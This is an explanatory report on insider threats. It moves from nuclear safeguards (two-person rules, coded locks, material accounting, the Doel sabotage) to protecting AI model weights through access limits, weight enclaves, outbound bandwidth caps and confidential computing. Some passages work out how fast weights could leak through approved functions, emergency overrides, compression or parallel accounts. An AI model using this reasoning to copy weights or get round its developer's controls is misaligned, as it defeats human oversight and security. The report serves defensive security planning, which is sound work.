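Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. The American version requires two authorised people who each understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who couldn't tell a repair from sabotage would not count as the second person. The key switches in a Minuteman missile's launch room are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once.

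Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is disloyal. If loyalty has no influence on who works with whom, the chance that both members of a given pair are disloyal is one in a million. But a disloyal employee can also bribe, trick or threaten an honest partner. If $p$ is the share of staff who are disloyal and $q$ is the chance of winning over an honest partner, the risk from one pair is

$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$

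With $q$ at 1 per cent, the second term adds about 20 in a million, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from honest people who give in. The table uses invented inputs to show the chance, per million, that everyone in a team will go along with a theft.

| Team | 1 in 1,000 staff disloyal | 1 in 100 staff disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Two people, honest partner never gives way | 1 | 100 |
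| Two people, honest partner gives way 1% of the time | 21 | 298 |
| Two people, honest partner gives way 10% of the time | 201 | 2,080 |
| Three people, each honest partner gives way 1% of the time | 0.3 | 7 |

The rule cuts the risk about 48-fold at 1 per cent, but only fivefold at 10 per cent. Adding a third person helps a great deal in theory, though someone who sees two colleagues agree on a plan may find it harder to refuse.

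The right-hand column matters because the same event can tempt many people at once. In three of the seven nuclear insider cases that Camp and Williams reviewed, the thieves acted after the collapse of the Soviet Union had cut their pay. At Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian nuclear plant, the director of stable isotope production recruited eight colleagues, including engineers, chemists and finance officers, to help him steal isotopes and sell them. Other workers failed to report the thefts and said there was no other way to make money, so a second person in the room would have been little use at that plant. Investigators caught the group because its members bought houses and cars they couldn't afford on their salaries.

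Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of insider crimes. They also describe a group of insiders who tried in 1998 to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb, from a Russian weapons plant. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, none rated a conspiracy as a highly credible threat.

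Sandia National Laboratories studied 23 attempted and successful high-value heists and found that conspiracies were more common than lone insiders (Bunn and Sagan, 2018, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*). The difference from 10 per cent isn't surprising, since a lone insider is less likely to be able to rob a place with strong security. Camp and Williams report in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat* that inside help in those heists came most often from people acting under threat. It can be hard to tell afterwards who was willing. After the Northern Bank kidnappings, prosecutors charged one of the two managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

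Managers also have to decide who works with whom. If 200 people have access and one in 1,000 people is disloyal, there is a 1.7 per cent chance that at least two of the 200 are disloyal. If staff choose their own partners, those two can volunteer together and the rule gives no protection. If a manager assigns permanent partners at random, the chance that two disloyal people are paired is only one in 199.

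Permanent partners tend to become friends, however, and people don't like to report their friends. Changing partners at random every day avoids this, but over 250 shifts the two disloyal employees would have a 72 per cent chance of working together at least once. They could do less with the opportunity if they learned of it only when the shift began, so a manager who changes partners often should keep the next day's list secret.

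### The open valve at Doel

On 5 August 2014 somebody sabotaged the fourth reactor at Doel, a nuclear power plant near Antwerp. The saboteur opened by hand a valve designed to empty the turbine's lubricating oil quickly into a reserve tank if there was a fire. About 65,000 litres drained in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the saboteur also turned the valve's indicator so that it still showed "closed".

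The turbine ran dry and seized up. It is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so the reactor was not damaged. BRF puts the cost of repairs and lost production at nearly €140 million. According to *Doel 4*, an account by the plant's operator, Electrabel, 600 people worked on the turbine before the reactor restarted on 19 December.

Investigators concluded that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had sabotaged the plant, The Brussels Times reports in *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. There was no camera near the valve. Staff passes opened more doors than people's jobs required, which left too many possible suspects. The authorities closed the file in 2022 without finding the culprit, and nobody has claimed responsibility.

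Investigators considered terrorism early on. A worker named Ilyass Boughalab had passed a security review in 2009 and had access to a vital area of the plant, then left in late 2012 to fight with a terrorist group in Syria. That was almost two years before the sabotage, so he can't have opened the valve himself. Another possibility is an employee with a grudge against management.

Belgium's nuclear regulator then made all the country's nuclear power stations adopt the "four eyes" principle, under which staff may enter certain areas only in pairs. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* also lists extra cameras and changes to the passes. Electrabel put more locks on major equipment and banned staff from some areas altogether. A ban is better than requiring pairs where no one needs to be in the area.

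One person has to be able to open a fire valve in an emergency, so requiring two people at the valve could have cost lives. The Belgian rule instead covers entry to the area. It might not have stopped the saboteur, who could have waited until a partner looked away, but detectives would have had a witness and far fewer suspects. Camp and Williams count the lack of a two-person rule among the likely failures at Doel, though nobody can be certain while the saboteur remains unknown. In *Insider Threat* (2018), Edwards, Scott and Rodger of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory warn that nuclear sites may rely too heavily on rules in general.

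Intelligence agencies have tried the two-person rule on files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA computer systems, used simple software to copy huge numbers of secret documents at a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed tools to detect unusual activity. Within weeks, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. The rule works for files if the computer itself requires a second person's approval to copy them, because a colleague in the same room may not notice a copy command.

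### Locks inside the weapon

Requiring people to work in pairs is little use if an army captures a base and everyone in it. In the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons at the bases of several NATO allies, and some of the weapons were already attached to allied aircraft. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases with members of Congress in 1960 and later recalled seeing a single young American soldier with a rifle guarding armed planes. The soldier could hardly have stopped the allied government or a group of its officers from taking the bombs.

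Engineers proposed a coded lock, later called a permissive action link, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The lock is a switch buried in the weapon that keeps the arming circuits disconnected until somebody enters the right code. The people who guard and maintain the weapon don't have the code. A commander elsewhere releases the code only when the president has authorised the weapon's use. Getting round the lock means taking the weapon apart, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes.

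A lock gives no protection if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the code for unlocking the missiles had been eight zeros until 1977. In his account, the generals made the lock useless because they worried more about a delay in wartime than about an unauthorised launch. About ten years later, the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

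The public can't settle the dispute without the original records. Even if Blair was right, a rogue officer would still have needed a second officer to turn the other key, and normally a second crew in another launch room. His explanation is plausible because the generals would have got the blame if a missile had failed to launch. An AI company's head of product has similar reasons to prefer a password that everybody knows.

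The danger these locks guard against nearly arose in Turkey on 15 July 2016, when part of the armed forces tried to overthrow the government. Outside experts believed the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces also use. The Turkish authorities cut the base's outside power for about a week, leaving American units to rely on generators, and arrested its Turkish commander, whom they accused of helping the plotters.

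There is no public evidence that anyone tried to take the bombs. American guards protected them in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, so raiders would have had to fight the guards and break into a vault before reaching the coded locks. The locks would have made it hard to set off a bomb quickly, but they couldn't have stopped a group from carrying one away and removing its nuclear material, which the Turkish state would have had time to try if it had turned hostile.

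Encryption works like a coded lock for files, but it needs a much longer code. A six-digit code is enough for a weapon that permits only a few guesses, since a thief allowed ten would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it. But a thief with a copy of an encrypted file can make unlimited guesses on their own computer, which could try all million six-digit codes in a moment. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so a machine trying a trillion a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in $10^{47}$ of them. Coded locks therefore work very well for copies in storage, but not for a model in use, because the chips have to work on readable weights.

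### Counting what is there

A coded lock makes a stolen weapon harder to use, but the owner still has to notice that the weapon has gone. A nuclear plant checks this by comparing the material it should have with the material it finds:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A plant's measured stock rarely matches its records exactly, even when nothing has been stolen, because scales are imprecise and powder collects in pipes and ducts. The plant therefore treats small differences as normal and investigates only those above a set limit. A thief who knows the limit can avoid an investigation by taking too little to exceed it.

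Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Luch institute in Podolsk in 1992, knew the limit because his job was to weigh the uranium, keep the accounts and hand it out to research teams. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, estimate that he took some home 25 to 30 times over three and a half months, when he was alone in the laboratory. That is 50 to 60 grams each time. Luch had no radiation monitors at the exits and no two-person rule.

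The laboratory treated losses of up to 3 per cent as unavoidable. Hobbs and Moran say Smirnov took about 1 per cent a month, while Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, says he took 1 per cent of the facility's material in total. Both can be right if the percentage refers to the uranium that passed through the laboratory while he was stealing. That would have been about 150 kilograms, so he could have taken three times what he stole before exceeding the limit.

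Luch never noticed the theft. Smirnov ran into three neighbours at Podolsk railway station, and police who suspected them of stealing batteries arrested him too by mistake. He told the police what was in his bag because he feared they would open the containers and contaminate the room. He had hoped to buy a new stove and refrigerator with the money from the sale. A court gave him three years' probation.

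A separate bookkeeper and better analysis of the numbers would each have made the theft harder. Suppose (with invented figures) that honest errors in a plant's monthly count have a standard deviation of half a kilogram, and that the plant investigates whenever 1.5 kilograms or more seems to be missing. A thief who takes half a kilogram every month has only about a 24 per cent chance of triggering an investigation within a year.

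If the plant also adds up the monthly differences, the thefts contribute 6 kilograms to the total by the end of the year. Honest errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only about 1.7 kilograms. An annual limit set at three standard deviations, like the monthly limit, would catch the thief about 68 per cent of the time. Spreading the thefts over many months therefore helps the thief only if nobody checks the total.

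The plant also has to choose measurements that would reveal a theft. The group at Elektrokhimpribor took 5 to 10 per cent of a solution containing the isotopes and replaced it with distilled water, so a check on the volume would have shown nothing wrong.

Many stores seal containers and check that the seals are unbroken, to avoid measuring the contents repeatedly. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 commonly used types of seal. The researchers defeated every type without being detected by the normal inspection, in about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware shop.

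Radiation monitors at the exits can catch material that the accounts miss, but they sometimes miss it too. A company gave an American security expert a radioactive sample that it was confident its monitor would detect, and he carried it through undetected three times out of five. At Los Alamos, a monitor did catch a technician named Alex Maestas as he tried to leave with a 50-gram piece of gold contaminated with plutonium. This was the only clear success for a protective measure in Camp and Williams's seven cases.

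### Weapons that went missing

Accurate records don't help if nobody checks them against the weapons. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a bomber bound for Louisiana, where the missiles were to be disposed of. All 12 should have had dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber sat overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day and sat on the ground for about nine more hours before someone noticed. For roughly 36 hours, nobody in the Air Force knew that the warheads had left their store.

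Several people at Minot were supposed to check the missiles before the flight. Some skipped the check, and the bomber's navigator looked only at the six missiles with dummy warheads. If four checkers work independently and each misses one error in ten, all four will miss the same error once in 10,000 times. If each later checker trusts the one before, all four will miss it once in ten times. Nobody at Minot was trying to steal anything, but an insider who knew about these habits would have found theft easier.

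Ordinary weapons go missing much more often. In 2021 the Associated Press counted at least 1,900 American military firearms lost or stolen during the 2010s, some of which later turned up in violent crimes. The news agency called its total an undercount because some services had withheld information. Rifles go missing despite serial numbers and armoury inventories because armies own so many and let so many people handle them.

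Keeping a running total of the data each person sends out of the network works for files. Counting items does not, because a file can be copied without changing the count.

### Employers who expect theft

Casinos and diamond mines never assume that their staff are honest. Bunn and Sagan write that these employers expect some minor theft despite screening and searches. Most AI companies probably don't think of their own staff this way.

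In 2013 Bunn and Kathryn Glynn, also of Harvard, interviewed security managers at casinos and drug companies to see what nuclear sites could learn from them. According to Camp and Williams, Bunn and Glynn made nine recommendations, including constant video surveillance and winning employees' support. That support is useful even where employers assume their workers might steal, because people are easier to watch when they cooperate.

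Casinos build checks against theft into routine work. Dealers show both sides of their empty hands to the cameras before leaving the table, and teams usually count the takings together on camera. The staff who watch the cameras normally report to different managers than the dealers do, so a crooked floor manager can't order them to look away. Makers of drugs such as opioids keep the drugs in vaults and compare how much of an ingredient goes into each batch with how much comes out. American law requires these companies to report a theft or significant loss within one business day of discovering it.

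Every dealer has to show empty hands, so nobody takes it as an accusation. This avoids much of the trouble with the monitoring system in the previous section, which flagged about 20 honest employees for every thief. A company could likewise have a second person review every large file transfer, no matter who requested it. Honest staff would lose some time but have less reason to feel insulted.

A casino can accept a small theft when preventing it would cost more than the loss. Bunn and Glynn acknowledged that nuclear sites can't accept such losses. The owner of model weights can't either, because one successful theft gives the thief the complete file. However, the casino methods of constant surveillance and separate duties still apply to files that can be copied.

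### Fewer sites and fewer items

These measures cost money at every site, and some sites will always apply them badly. If each of 50 sites has a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 40 per cent. With five such sites it is about 5 per cent, and the owner can spend the money saved on better guards for those five.

Some governments have given up their highly enriched uranium. Kazakhstan agreed, in return for compensation, to give up about 600 kilograms it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and an American team flew the material out of a factory there in 1994. More than 30 countries have since got rid of all their highly enriched uranium, often by converting research reactors to a less dangerous fuel. But South Africa refused American requests to give up the material at Pelindaba, even after the break-in there.

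Destroying a stock removes the need to guard it, but the work can take decades. The United States began destroying its main stockpile of chemical weapons, about 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents, in 1990 and had to guard whatever remained until it finished in July 2023.

Inspectors also cannot confirm the destruction of anything a government hasn't declared. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

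Sometimes an owner doesn't know what it has. After doctors eradicated smallpox, governments agreed to keep the virus at only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. In July 2014 American government scientists found six vials labelled as smallpox in the cold storage room of a laboratory near Washington. No inventory had listed the vials, so none had shown them as missing. They had probably been there for decades, and two still contained live virus.

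Concentrating a stock at one site may also let an insider there reach everything, as Joshua Schulte could when he copied the CIA's whole archive of hacking tools from one set of backups. The owner therefore needs to divide the store internally, so that each person can open only part of it.

Having fewer sites and destroying what nobody needs also works for files that can be copied, and deleting a file costs almost nothing. Finding every copy is harder. Engineers routinely make backups and test copies, much as the scientists of the 1950s filled their freezers, but far faster. A developer that deletes its old copies will have new ones within weeks, so it has to record each copy when somebody makes it and set a date for deleting it.

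## How can model weights be made hard to take?

A fault while training a large model could destroy weeks of work, so engineers save all the weights every few hours in a file called a checkpoint. A three-month run with a checkpoint every three hours produces 720 of them. Engineers delete most, but one from late in the run is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

### Where someone could copy the file

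During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and checkpoints go to a storage system. Researchers later load the finished model to test it, adjust it and study how it works inside. Other engineers prepare a version that is cheaper to run and send it to the data centres that serve customers. Each group of machines there holds a complete copy in memory.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Who works there | Main defences |
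|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip memory, checkpoints | Engineers who run and repair the job | Approved code only, limits on outgoing data |
| Storage | Disks, backups | Storage administrators | Encryption, few copies, joint approval |
| Research | Memory of research machines | Researchers who test and change the model | Restricted tools, limits on outgoing data |
| Transfer | Network links, drives | Staff who set up new sites | Encryption, joint approval |
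| Public service | Memory of many machines | Operators, repair technicians | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data |
| Another organisation's site | That organisation's machines | Its own staff | Tamper-resistant hardware |

Encryption protects model weights most when they are being stored or transferred. At the other stages, the weights have to be readable, and honest staff have to keep the machines running.

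### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, RAND wants weights kept only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, they are stored in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve copying the whole file, for example to a new data centre. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the system records each one.

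RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has permission to use. If anyone opens it, the security team gets an alert. Many of the experts RAND interviewed thought such decoys were ineffective.

The next step is to cut the number of people who can reach the real copies. If a share $p$ of staff is disloyal and $n$ people have access, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is

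$1 - (1 - p)^n$

| People with access | 1 in 1,000 disloyal | 1 in 100 disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |

Cutting the list of people with access from 200 to 20 has the same effect as making the staff ten times more trustworthy, and a company knows how to shorten a list. But the formula assumes that nobody is trying to recruit these people. A foreign intelligence service that learns the 20 names can give each person ten times as much attention, so the list also needs protection.

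RAND's SL3 limits on how many people can access the weights depend on the type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own programs on the weights if the system restricts how much comes out, up to 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Even 20 is not a generous number, because keeping two of them on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness.

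The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They disagreed partly about what counts as access, since good tools could let many researchers do their work without being able to copy the weights.

### Joint approval and the keys

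Thiergart and colleagues want computers to enforce the two-person rule for important operations on protected weights. At least one of the two approvers must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted kind of employee in their scheme.

RAND warns that staff must have no way to bypass the second approval. Many software systems have an emergency override because a service can fail at night when only one engineer is awake. A dishonest engineer can use the same override, or wait for a real failure and use it then. At SL5, RAND recommends leaving the service down rather than breaking a security rule, which few companies with paying customers would accept today.

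Approvals also become less effective when they are frequent, because someone who approves 40 legitimate requests a day will soon stop reading them. Giving people tools for everyday work that don't need access to the weights file makes requests rare. A request to copy all the weights should be unusual enough that the second person asks why.

A company can also require joint approval to use the encryption keys. It can keep them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it, or split a key so that several holders must combine their parts. An administrator who copies only the encrypted file then cannot read the weights. Joint approval of key use suits rare events such as opening a backup.

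Requiring three key holders to unlock the weights is impractical in daily operation. Machines in a large data centre restart at all hours, and each one needs the key before it can load the model. No company can gather three people every time, so software has to release the key instead. An insider who controls a machine could then request the key as if the machine had just restarted. The key system therefore needs to check whether the machine is running the approved software.

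### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections. Protected weights may be loaded and run only in smaller areas inside it, called weight enclaves. All work that needs the weights directly happens there, including training, answering questions and studying the model's internals. Everything else happens outside the enclaves, so fewer programs and people come near the weights.

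An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The signature is a number that only the approver's key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the code. So an employee with a login can't simply run a program that copies the weights.

A signature proves that somebody approved the code, but the code may still be dangerous. RAND gives the example of a function that reads out a single weight. It looks harmless, but a user could copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. A 2-terabyte file with two bytes per weight holds a trillion weights. Copying them all would take 32 years at a thousand calls a second, but less than 12 days at a million calls a second. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a program could do if someone ran it continuously for days.

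Several approved programs can also leak more together than any one of them leaks alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or merging many small operations into a few large, verified ones. They leave open whether either method is practical for training and research.

These rules burden researchers most. They normally write a few lines of code, look at the result and write a few more, but they can't work interactively like this in an enclave. Someone who would have tried 20 small changes in an afternoon may need 20 rounds of testing and signing. RAND adds that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, so it wouldn't be allowed even at SL3.

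RAND offers three ways to let SL3 research continue. The first is to give researchers a small set of functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse. One could take an input and return the model's final result, and another could return the signals needed to adjust the model. The second is to let researchers run any code but tightly limit how much data comes out. The third is to let them do anything on a computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. This option is the most flexible and the most expensive, and it relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper.

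Thiergart and colleagues plan for stronger attackers and don't allow the second option inside an enclave. They do let AI models write and run their own experiments, which would produce far more code than people could review. Those experiments run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

### Limiting what can leave

Model weights fill a very large file, so a slow enough connection can delay a thief who has defeated every other defence. Transferring a 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

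Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to set this limit, so that software can't raise it and it would hold even if nobody had noticed the theft. RAND suggests that at SL4, the amount of data that can leave in a year should be no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second, which is slower than an old telephone modem.

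| What the thief needs | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 25 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| A compressed copy, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |

Compression can make a model faster to steal, because the model doesn't need all its precision. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many large models are also built from parts that handle different inputs, and a thief might get dangerous abilities from only some of them. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, a thief limited to 1 megabit a second would need less than three weeks.

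Parallel routes weaken the limit just as much. Ten connections that each carry 1 megabit a second would let the full file out in 18.5 days, so the limit has to apply to their total. RAND's example for SL3 would give each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and allow perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to remove the compressed copy, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 10 months. Together the accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 per cent of a 2-terabyte file, although RAND suggests a ceiling of 1 per cent in the same passage.

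Network limits don't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a drive. A 2-terabyte drive is smaller than a phone, and a thief who has filled one can walk out with it in a few minutes. The defence therefore also needs physical measures: disabled sockets, a ban on personal devices and frequent inspections. RAND recommends isolated networks at SL5, and would let staff carry approved data out of them only on encrypted media that each hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For this model the limit is 20 gigabytes, so a thief would have to smuggle out 25 full discs to get the compressed copy.

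The limit slows a theft, which helps only if somebody notices the leak. Google took 19 months to discover what Linwei Ding had copied. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could have taken the full file three times in that period. A developer also needs to measure how much data leaves and investigate when it is more than the work requires. RAND recommends testing this at SL4 with a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to reach the internet, and with staff who search for ways to get data out.

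Legitimate traffic also makes a low limit hard to keep. As Thiergart and colleagues state, the limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. That is a reasonable assumption for a research group. But if a million people are reading a chatbot's answers at once, and each receives 200 bits (about 25 letters) a second, the service needs 200 megabits a second, which is enough to copy out the full file in 22 hours.

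A developer could divide the service among 100 enclaves, each limited to 2 megabits a second. A thief who controlled one enclave would need 93 days to copy the weights. Controlling all 100 would cut the time back to 22 hours, because the thief could copy a different hundredth of the weights from each.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic instead, for example by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer. They haven't yet set a figure for the limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly over the whole idea of a limit. Some called it incredibly useful and said it need not disturb legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both groups may have been right about different kinds of work, since a limit that suits a laboratory would severely restrict a public service.

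The outbound limit also does little to stop distillation, in which someone such as a competitor collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, without taking the weights file. The answers are small and go out through the model's normal service. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original.

### What the limit costs in training

A developer that can't get enough electricity at one site may want to train a model across several. The sites then have to keep their copies of the weights synchronized. In the simplest method, each site calculates a change for every weight and sends these changes to the others, so each message is about as large as the model. Over a 1-megabit-per-second connection, one exchange would take half a year.

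Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They mention one speculative scheme in which the sites would exchange updates this way once a day.

If each training step takes 10 seconds (an invented figure), a site would complete 8,640 steps between daily exchanges, and the copies could drift far apart. With three sites, each sending a drive to the other two, couriers would make six deliveries a day, or more than 2,000 a year, and somebody would have to account for every drive.

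Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. They ask whether a long-distance connection could be safe enough if the data passed through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the data. If not, a developer has to train at one site or accept a weaker limit.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing offers a way to keep readable weights from the people who run the machines. The method works in four steps:

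1. The weights arrive at the machine encrypted.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the software it has started, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The system that holds the decryption key checks the record and releases the key only if the software is on the approved list.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area, does the calculation and sends out only the answer.

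This lets a machine that restarts at night prove what it is running and get the key without waking anyone. It also makes a dishonest administrator much less dangerous. Administrators normally control everything on a computer, including its memory, but here the chip blocks them from reading the protected part.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on the need for confidential computing, though they disagreed about many of the other stronger measures. RAND places it at Security Level 4 (SL4). The program approved to use the weights must be unable to output them or their decryption key, and the hardware must resist physical attack.

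Commercial products don't yet meet the last condition, because vendors' threat models exclude physical attack, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. This is a serious gap for insider security, because repair technicians open machines every day. Until vendors close it, confidential computing will protect weights much better from people who only have software access than from people who can open the machines, who will still need to be escorted and monitored by camera.

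Thiergart and colleagues also point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. They want AI chips that protect themselves even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer, and that encrypt the data they send to one another.

Confidential computing also makes legitimate debugging harder. When a large job crashes, engineers often look through the machine's memory to find the cause, but the chip now hides that memory. A developer could provide a special version of the software that reveals more, but would then have to guard that version as closely as the weights.

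### What developers say they have in place

The most specific public account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reports that the company had introduced more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights, a list of approved software for staff computers and limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic called the bandwidth limits preliminary and gave no figure, but expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to remove a model before somebody noticed. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data left its systems. Any developer could gain the same knowledge before choosing a final limit.

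OpenAI described similar measures in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* in June 2024. It said that access to stored research weights needed approval from more than one person and that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. In its August 2025 documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned access control, outbound controls and monitoring but gave little detail.

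A list of approved addresses stops a thief from sending the file to an unknown server, but not to a personal account with an approved cloud company, the kind Ding used. A speed limit would slow the transfer wherever it went, so the two controls work best together.

Google has described a system, Binary Authorization for Borg, that checks whether software has been reviewed before it runs in the company's data centres. This resembles the signed-code rule for enclaves, but Google presents it as protection for its software and users' data in general. The description gives little detail about how researchers access the weights of Google's Gemini models. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for dangerous models aims for a RAND security level.

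All of this information comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI said an outside consultancy had tested its research systems, but it didn't publish the results. None of the three has published a test in which outsiders with an employee's login tried to remove a file the size of a model. A developer could run such a test safely with a file of random numbers. The announcements also don't include how many people have access, how often staff use emergency overrides or how fast data can leave.

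The best outside view is an informal one from Thiergart, who works with the companies on security. In May 2025, she thought a few advanced developers might be starting on parts of SL4, while some were well below the rest. She said none of this was public. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing to their draft. Their help shows that both companies are interested in enclaves, but contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft, and neither company has said it has built what the draft describes.

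### What does not exist yet

For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked the work that AI security most needs. Three of their top ten items concern the technology in this section: confidential computing (fourth), a tamper-proof module for weights (eighth), and formal verification of security properties (ninth).

A tamper-proof module would go further than confidential computing. RAND described it in 2024 as a sealed device that holds the weights permanently. Users could query the model or adjust it in limited ways, but the hardware would have no function for exporting the weights. Organisations that verify the identity of websites already keep their most important keys in similar devices. Such a device would be harder to build for a large model, which needs many chips working together, than for a tiny key, and RAND knew of no such device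 for AI.

Many design questions remain. A developer needs to load the model onto more devices when demand rises, but any function that copies weights between devices is also a route for theft. Training is harder to secure, because the devices would have to exchange updates constantly and a thief might reconstruct the weights from those updates. RAND wants the casing to meet level 6 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic equipment, but the standard has only four levels, so level 6 would first have to be defined.

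Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property, for example that no sequence of requests can make an interface reveal the weights. Such a proof would rule out leaks from combinations of individually harmless functions, which ordinary testing can't do because there are too many combinations to try. The proof would cover only the design, so it would not show that the factory built the chip correctly or that the chip gives off no revealing radio signals.

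*AI Security Priorities* discloses that some of the people who wrote it have a commercial interest in its recommendations. One, for example, co-founded a company whose products relate closely to formal verification. The paper went through independent review, and the wider group produced the ranking. RAND's experts had also ranked confidential computing near the top two years earlier.

The hardware will take years even if money is available. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to negotiate with manufacturers now. They don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart also listed whether a model could still answer questions under SL5 as an open question. Nevo proposes that the American government test this at small pilot sites, which would run models but not train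 them.

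## How are impostors and authorised users kept from misusing a dangerous model?

Limits on copying the weights don't stop someone with a login from misusing a model on the developer's own machines with its safeguards off. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. A connection limited to 25 kilobits a second would take years to transmit the weights, but only about half a minute to transmit a 100-kilobyte exploit.

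### Restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Other organisations spent two months lobbying to join, and by June more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

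The successor in late 2026 is Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with stronger safeguards. An impostor who gets into the restricted programme therefore gains the same access as someone who disables Fable 5.2's stronger safeguards.

OpenAI similarly offers vetted defenders more permissive models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

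Anthropic has published its admission rules in some detail. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
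| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

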